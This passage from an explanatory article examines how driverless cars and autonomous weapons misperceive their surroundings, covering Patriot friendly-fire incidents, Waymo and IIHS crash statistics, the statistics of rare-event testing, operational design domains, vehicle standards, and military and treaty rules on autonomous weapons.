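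Petrov may not have been the last person who could have prevented a war. His superiors would have had to decide how to respond, and they could have waited for radar data. In both alarms, people used knowledge that was not in the warning system, such as where Khrushchev was or how a nuclear attack would probably begin. The Patriot crew had less time to consider such evidence, and their training discouraged them from doubting what the screen showed.

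### When doing nothing is dangerous

A driverless car that isn't sure what it has detected can usually slow down and stop. Stopping is sometimes dangerous on a fast road, but it is a reasonable default almost everywhere else. An air-defence crew has no similarly safe default, because if they hold fire and the object is a missile, they or the people they are defending may die.

The difference can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, M the harm from ignoring a real threat and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting causes less expected harm than waiting when

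p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when there is more than about a 0.1 percent chance that the pedestrian is real. Suppose a missile would kill all ten soldiers in a battery, and firing on an aircraft by mistake would kill its crew of two. Counting only lives, the soldiers should fire if the probability that the target is a missile is above 2/12, or about 17 percent.

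A 17 percent threshold is hard to reach when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. With one missile for every 4,000 allied flights, the odds that an object is a missile are 1 to 4,000 before any other evidence. Raising them to 1 to 5, which is 17 percent, takes a radar reading that a missile is 800 times as likely to produce as a friendly aircraft is. The wide criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile may well have fallen short of that. The calculation is crude, because most of those flights were nowhere near a given battery and a missile can kill many more than ten people, but it shows why a rule that works when there are many missiles can be wrong when friendly aircraft far outnumber them.

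After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. But Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

This dilemma mostly affects defensive weapons. A drone searching for tanks can usually skip a doubtful target, and its side loses only an opportunity. The commanders in Poland and South Korea whose radars had detected birds also had time to send someone to look. The dilemma is hardest for weapons that must stop an attack quickly, which are also the ones armies have the strongest reasons to automate.

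### The same error in every machine

Critics of automation argue that identical software will repeat the same error in every machine that uses it, and Uber's crash supports them. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The other Volvos in the fleet used the same driving system, so any of them could have made the same mistake with a pedestrian who crossed in the same place.

Human drivers' errors vary more than those of cars that share software. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has an independent 1 percent chance of crashing in a certain kind of snowstorm. About ten will crash in each storm. If 1,000 cars instead share software that fails in 1 percent of such storms, all 1,000 will crash in about one storm out of 100 and none will crash in the others. Both groups average ten crashes per storm, but a city can cope with ten crashes at once more easily than with a thousand.

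Identical software produces identical errors only in similar conditions. A fault in recognising ramp-closure signs does not affect a car that never encounters one. Weapons have an additional problem because an enemy will look for the conditions that cause errors. An army that discovers a white sheet hides a tank from one drone can put white sheets on all its tanks. Maven's poor performance in snow would likewise have affected every user of the same model at once.

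Shared software also lets one correction reach every machine, which isn't possible with human drivers. Tesla's Smart Summon, for example, was involved in 97 reported crashes, none with injuries, and NHTSA closed its investigation after Tesla sent out software updates. Updates also seem to have reduced phantom braking in Teslas.

How much this helps depends on how soon the correction arrives. The expected number of repeated errors is

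machines × encounters per machine per day × chance of error × days until the correction

Suppose 3,000 cars each come across a certain kind of closed lane once every 100 days and drive into it 5 percent of the time. That makes 1.5 errors a day. The total would be 45 if the company takes a month to fix the software and about eight if it takes five days. Human drivers would never receive the fix, but they also wouldn't all have the same fault.

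The time it takes to fix a fault runs from when the fault appears, so it includes any delay in recognising it. If a Honda dealer tells a customer that braking for nothing is normal, the report may never reach an engineer. Army tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications years before the shootdowns. After the shootdowns, the Army developed new software to deal with many of the problems, but according to Hawley, plans to test it were still under way in late 2005, more than two years later. A carmaker can send out an update in days, while an army may have to test new weapon software for months or years because a mistake in it could kill people.

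A correction sent to every vehicle or launcher can give them all a new fault. The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby was a sensible response to the loss of the Tornado, and it reached units within days. Eleven days after that loss, the order helped to destroy the F-18, because switching a launcher back to ready now caused it to fire. Companies can limit this risk by installing an update on a few cars first and watching for new errors. An army at war may have to choose between giving every battery an untested correction and leaving them all with a known fault.

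## Comparison with human performance, testing and legal limits

Human drivers also fail to notice things. NHTSA surveyed US crashes from 2005 to 2007 and looked for the last critical error before each one. When a driver had made that error, it was a failure of recognition about 41 percent of the time, mostly because the driver was distracted or hadn't looked properly. An autonomous car that monitors the road constantly could therefore crash less often than human drivers, even if it makes errors that no person would make.

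### Waymo's crash record

Waymo itself made the largest comparison with human drivers. It compared its crash rate over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
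|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over those miles, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. They also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo's staff did the analysis, but they used crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, published the data and described the method in peer-reviewed papers. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

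The human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Alert, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate in the same way. The human figures also leave out freeways. Injury counts don't include errors that hurt nobody, such as the closed-lane incidents that led to California's freeway ban.

If false detections often made Waymo's cars brake needlessly, the cars behind should run into them. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48 percent below that of human drivers, its smallest advantage among the main types of injury crash, compared with 96 percent at intersections. Waymo's summary doesn't separate the crashes in which its car was in front. Even so, any needless braking has not pushed front-to-rear crashes above the human rate.

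The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). IIHS removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the federal crash reports, keeping only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

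The result for injuries is almost the same as Waymo's. But the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The whole comparison is based on 64 Waymo crashes. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't have to disclose their mileage.

### Snow and fog inside an average

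Neither comparison covers winter driving. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its data nor the human data include driving in snow. Public service in Denver began after the period covered by the data.

The evidence on fog is less clear. Nearly a third of the miles were driven in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is known for fog, although much of it hangs above the streets as low cloud. Waymo doesn't publish its crash rate in fog, and IIHS doesn't break down its results by weather or light.

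A low average crash rate can include a much higher rate in rare conditions. Suppose dense fog covers 1 percent of Waymo's miles and its cars have ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as elsewhere. Given the overall rate of 0.67, their rate would be about 0.61 outside fog and 6.1 in it. The cars would then have a higher injury crash rate in fog than the average human driver has across all weather, yet the overall reduction would still be 82 percent, compared with 84 percent if there were no fog.

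Most of the missing information is about human drivers. Calculating their crash rate in fog requires knowing how many miles people drive in fog, but the mileage records that Waymo uses are annual averages, so they can't be used to separate night driving from day driving, or fog from clear air.

Instead of comparing crashes per mile, a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, of the University of Central Florida, matched crashes of automated cars with similar crashes of human-driven ones. The automated cars did better in most situations, but at dawn and dusk their odds of a crash were about five times as high as those of human-driven cars. Low sun and long shadows might explain this. However, dawn and dusk are short, so the figure is probably based on few crashes, and the cars ran older software than today's.

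### When soldiers misidentify targets

Soldiers and aircrews also attack the wrong targets, often in good visibility. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, nearly a quarter of those killed in action. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather to identify them. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people.

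In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Longer observation doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In August 2021, American personnel watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

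This record of human errors is hard to compare with the evidence on machines. It consists of disasters that became public, with no count of how often crews identified a target correctly or held fire. The machine evidence is mostly scores on test images and includes no attacks. Estimating the expected number of wrongful attacks from Maven's image scores would require knowing how often people accept its false detections, and nobody has published that.

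Many failures also can't be blamed on the person or the machine alone. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado fired because they trusted the system's wrong label. A fair comparison would test soldiers alone, software alone and soldiers using the software on the same images in the same weather, including many images with no target. Maven's comparison with soldiers covered only part of this.

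### The rule of three

Testing has a similar problem with rare events. Suppose an event happens at an average rate of p per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is approximately

exp(−pn)

If an event happens at an average rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is exp(−pn). If that chance is below 5 percent and the event still hasn't happened, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower than p. Solving exp(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the tester needs about 3/p miles without the event. Showing that an event happens less than once per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without one.

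The distances grow quickly when the tester cares about one condition. The last column assumes that the event never happened in Waymo's 271 million miles.

| Share of miles with the condition | Total miles needed for 1 in 100 million | What 271 million miles can show |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 million | Rarer than 1 in 90 million |
| 10% | 3 billion | Rarer than 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 30 billion | Rarer than 1 in 900,000 |
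| 0.1% | 300 billion | Rarer than 1 in 90,000 |

A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would need about 115 years to cover 30 billion miles. If one event occurred during that driving, the required distance in the condition would rise from 300 million miles to about 474 million. Two events would raise it to about 630 million.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats every mile as a separate trial. 500 cars running the same software in one snowstorm are closer to a single trial than to 500. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the company changes the software. In practice a tester can carry over some of the old evidence, but how much is a matter of judgement.

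Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing them takes far fewer miles. If 1 percent of Waymo's miles were in fog, its cars have driven about 2.7 million miles in fog. At the average human rate, there would be about ten injury crashes over that distance, so a count of two for Waymo would be good evidence that its cars crash less often. Waymo may therefore already have driven enough to compare injury crashes in fog, but nobody has the matching figures for human drivers. It will be decades before any company has driven enough miles in fog to compare deaths.

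### Simulation, closed tracks and injected faults

Simulation is the least expensive way to repeat a rare event. A developer can simulate a pedestrian stepping out of fog a million times overnight, varying the fog, the clothing and the speed. But simulated fog only approximates real fog, and even a million successful runs can't rule out a failure caused by an effect the programmers left out.

Closed-track tests use real sensors and real water droplets, and the testers know exactly where every object is. Under the rule of three, it takes 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Few track experiments include nearly that many trials, and each trial of a missile may destroy the weapon.

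Injected faults help in another way. The tester deletes a real object from the software's list or adds a false one, then records whether the car still avoids a crash. This splits the problem in two:

(rate of collisions) = (rate of perception errors) × (share of errors that lead to a collision)

Suppose a developer wants to show that a car hits a pedestrian in fog less than once in 5 million foggy miles. Showing this directly would take 15 million foggy miles without such a collision. The developer could instead show that the car fails to detect a pedestrian less than once in 100,000 foggy miles, and that fewer than 2 percent of these misses lead to a collision. The first takes 300,000 foggy miles without a miss, and the second takes 150 injected misses without a collision. The combined confidence is a little lower, at least 90 percent, but the developer needs only one-fiftieth of the foggy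 miles.

But the injected errors have to resemble real ones. A developer would learn little about fog from a test that makes a pedestrian vanish for three scans in clear air. Fog may hide a pedestrian from several sensors until she is 25 metres away, so a much higher share of errors would end in a collision.

### The operational design domain

Because testing can't cover every condition, the main safeguard for driverless cars is to keep them out of conditions they can't handle. The company defines the permitted conditions in an operational design domain, which can specify roads, speed limits, times of day and weather.

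In the United States, the states handle most of the enforcement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to disclose the domain when it applies for a permit, and to design its cars so they can't drive themselves outside it. The department can restrict or suspend the permit. NHTSA can demand a recall if a car poses an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't approve domains in advance.

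The legal limits can be vague. When California cleared Waymo to charge for rides in 2021, the department announced that the cars could operate in rain and "light fog", but gave no minimum visibility in metres. An inspector could check from a car's records whether it had kept to a speed limit, but would have trouble proving that it had driven in fog thicker than allowed.

Fog can also thicken during a trip. A driverless car has to detect that it has left its domain and then reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It estimates visibility with the same sensors that the fog is impairing. A forecast helps with a storm that covers a whole city, but it won't predict a fog bank on one bridge, so a cautious company would set the limit well short of the point where its cars start failing to detect pedestrians.

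Driver assistance has no comparable barrier. The owner's manual may warn against using it in fog, but in many cars the driver can still switch it on. This is how the Teslas in NHTSA's low-visibility investigation ended up driving with impaired cameras.

### Vehicle standards in the United States and the UN

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main international standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, a subject usually called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to reduce the number of hazardous situations, both known and unknown.

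For example, a ghost object caused by coated glass is an unknown hazard until someone notices it. Once a test car brakes for one outside an office building, it becomes a known hazard with a triggering condition, the reflective façade. The developer can then add a filter, lower the car's speed or remove such streets from the operational design domain, and test again. Developers cannot design a specific test for a hazard they don't know about, so they have to search for unknown hazards with long drives, varied simulations and reports from cars already in service.

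The standard doesn't set a pass mark. Each company chooses how much remaining risk it will accept and has to justify the choice. No US law requires companies to follow the standard.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal test checks whether a driverless car can detect a pedestrian in snow. The nearest equivalent is the coming standard for automatic emergency braking, whose test procedure excludes precipitation and fog. Regulators depend heavily on crash reports instead. The IIHS researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, some because the automation wasn't engaged or no crash had occurred. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. If companies had to report their miles by weather, researchers could start to calculate crash rates in fog.

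Many countries outside the United States use UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority has to approve a model before sale. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. The maker must plan for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for example by slowing the car or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds to a request to take over, the car has to begin a safe stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, far more than anyone can see in dense fog, so the car must start slowing well before then.

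A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, would rely less on fixed tests. It would require the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough in its stated operating conditions.

### The law of war

Weapons have no equivalent of a state permit, but international law limits their use in three ways that bear on perception errors. First, the principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Second, the duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Third, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether a new weapon would break the law "in some or all circumstances".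 The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

"Some or all circumstances" should include bad weather. Suppose tests show that a drone's software correctly identifies tanks in a summer desert but often labels tractors as tanks in snow. A reviewer could approve it for the desert and prohibit it near snow-covered farms. None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate, so a commander has to decide whether a program that is right nine times in ten is enough to verify a target, and whether other feasible checks remain.

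### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the phrase, which also appeared in the 2012 version, is unclear.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and, for most of them, approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before use. If a later version is meant for a substantially different environment, the officials must review it again. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a system that changes through machine learning must also go through testing again. An autonomous weapon retrained overnight, as Maven's algorithms sometimes were for Ukraine, would therefore need new tests before anyone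 used it.

A review done before an attack can't account for weather that changes during it. The Department of Defense therefore requires a weapon to keep within set limits of time, area and environment, and to stop or consult an operator if it can't. This requirement is sensible, but it works only if the weapon can detect when it has left those limits. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector, for example, would not have triggered a stop.

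Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. This exemption appears to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the mode in use when the F-18 was shot down. The directive does not treat software that only advises people, such as Maven, as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software leading to an attack should count as a weapon.

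It is also uncertain how often the review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

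On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, so some of these provisions may have changed. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations, a risk the old review largely left out. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

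### The Geneva decision and the case for new limits

Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they made no commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

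Supporters of new limits argue that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can't know what it will encounter. The weapon may reach its search area after snow has fallen or a market has opened, when the commander's judgement about civilians is out of date. Supporters don't consider national legal reviews a sufficient safeguard, because governments carry them out in private and seldom publish the results. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict where and for how long others operate. These limits would be similar to an autonomous vehicle's operational design domain, but set by treaty.

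Opponents reply that existing law already covers the problem. They argue that a commander who sends a weapon known to fail in snow into a snowy town has neglected a precaution, whether the weapon is a drone or a howitzer. They also fear that a treaty would fix today's limits in place just as machines become better than people at telling targets apart. Such machines might have helped the F-15 pilots who misidentified their targets in 1994. The US government has gone further in relying on existing law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon now wants AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

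The opponents are right that the duties already exist. But a commander can take precautions against snow only if someone has measured how the weapon performs in it, and Maven's published figures are too vague to show this. A treaty would lead to these measurements only if it required tests.

Time limits reduce the risk even when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose fog has a 2 percent chance of covering the search area in any hour. A drone that circles for a day has a 38 percent chance of encountering it, compared with 2 percent for a drone that searches for one hour. A time limit would be much harder to apply to an air-defence battery, which may have to stay switched on for weeks.
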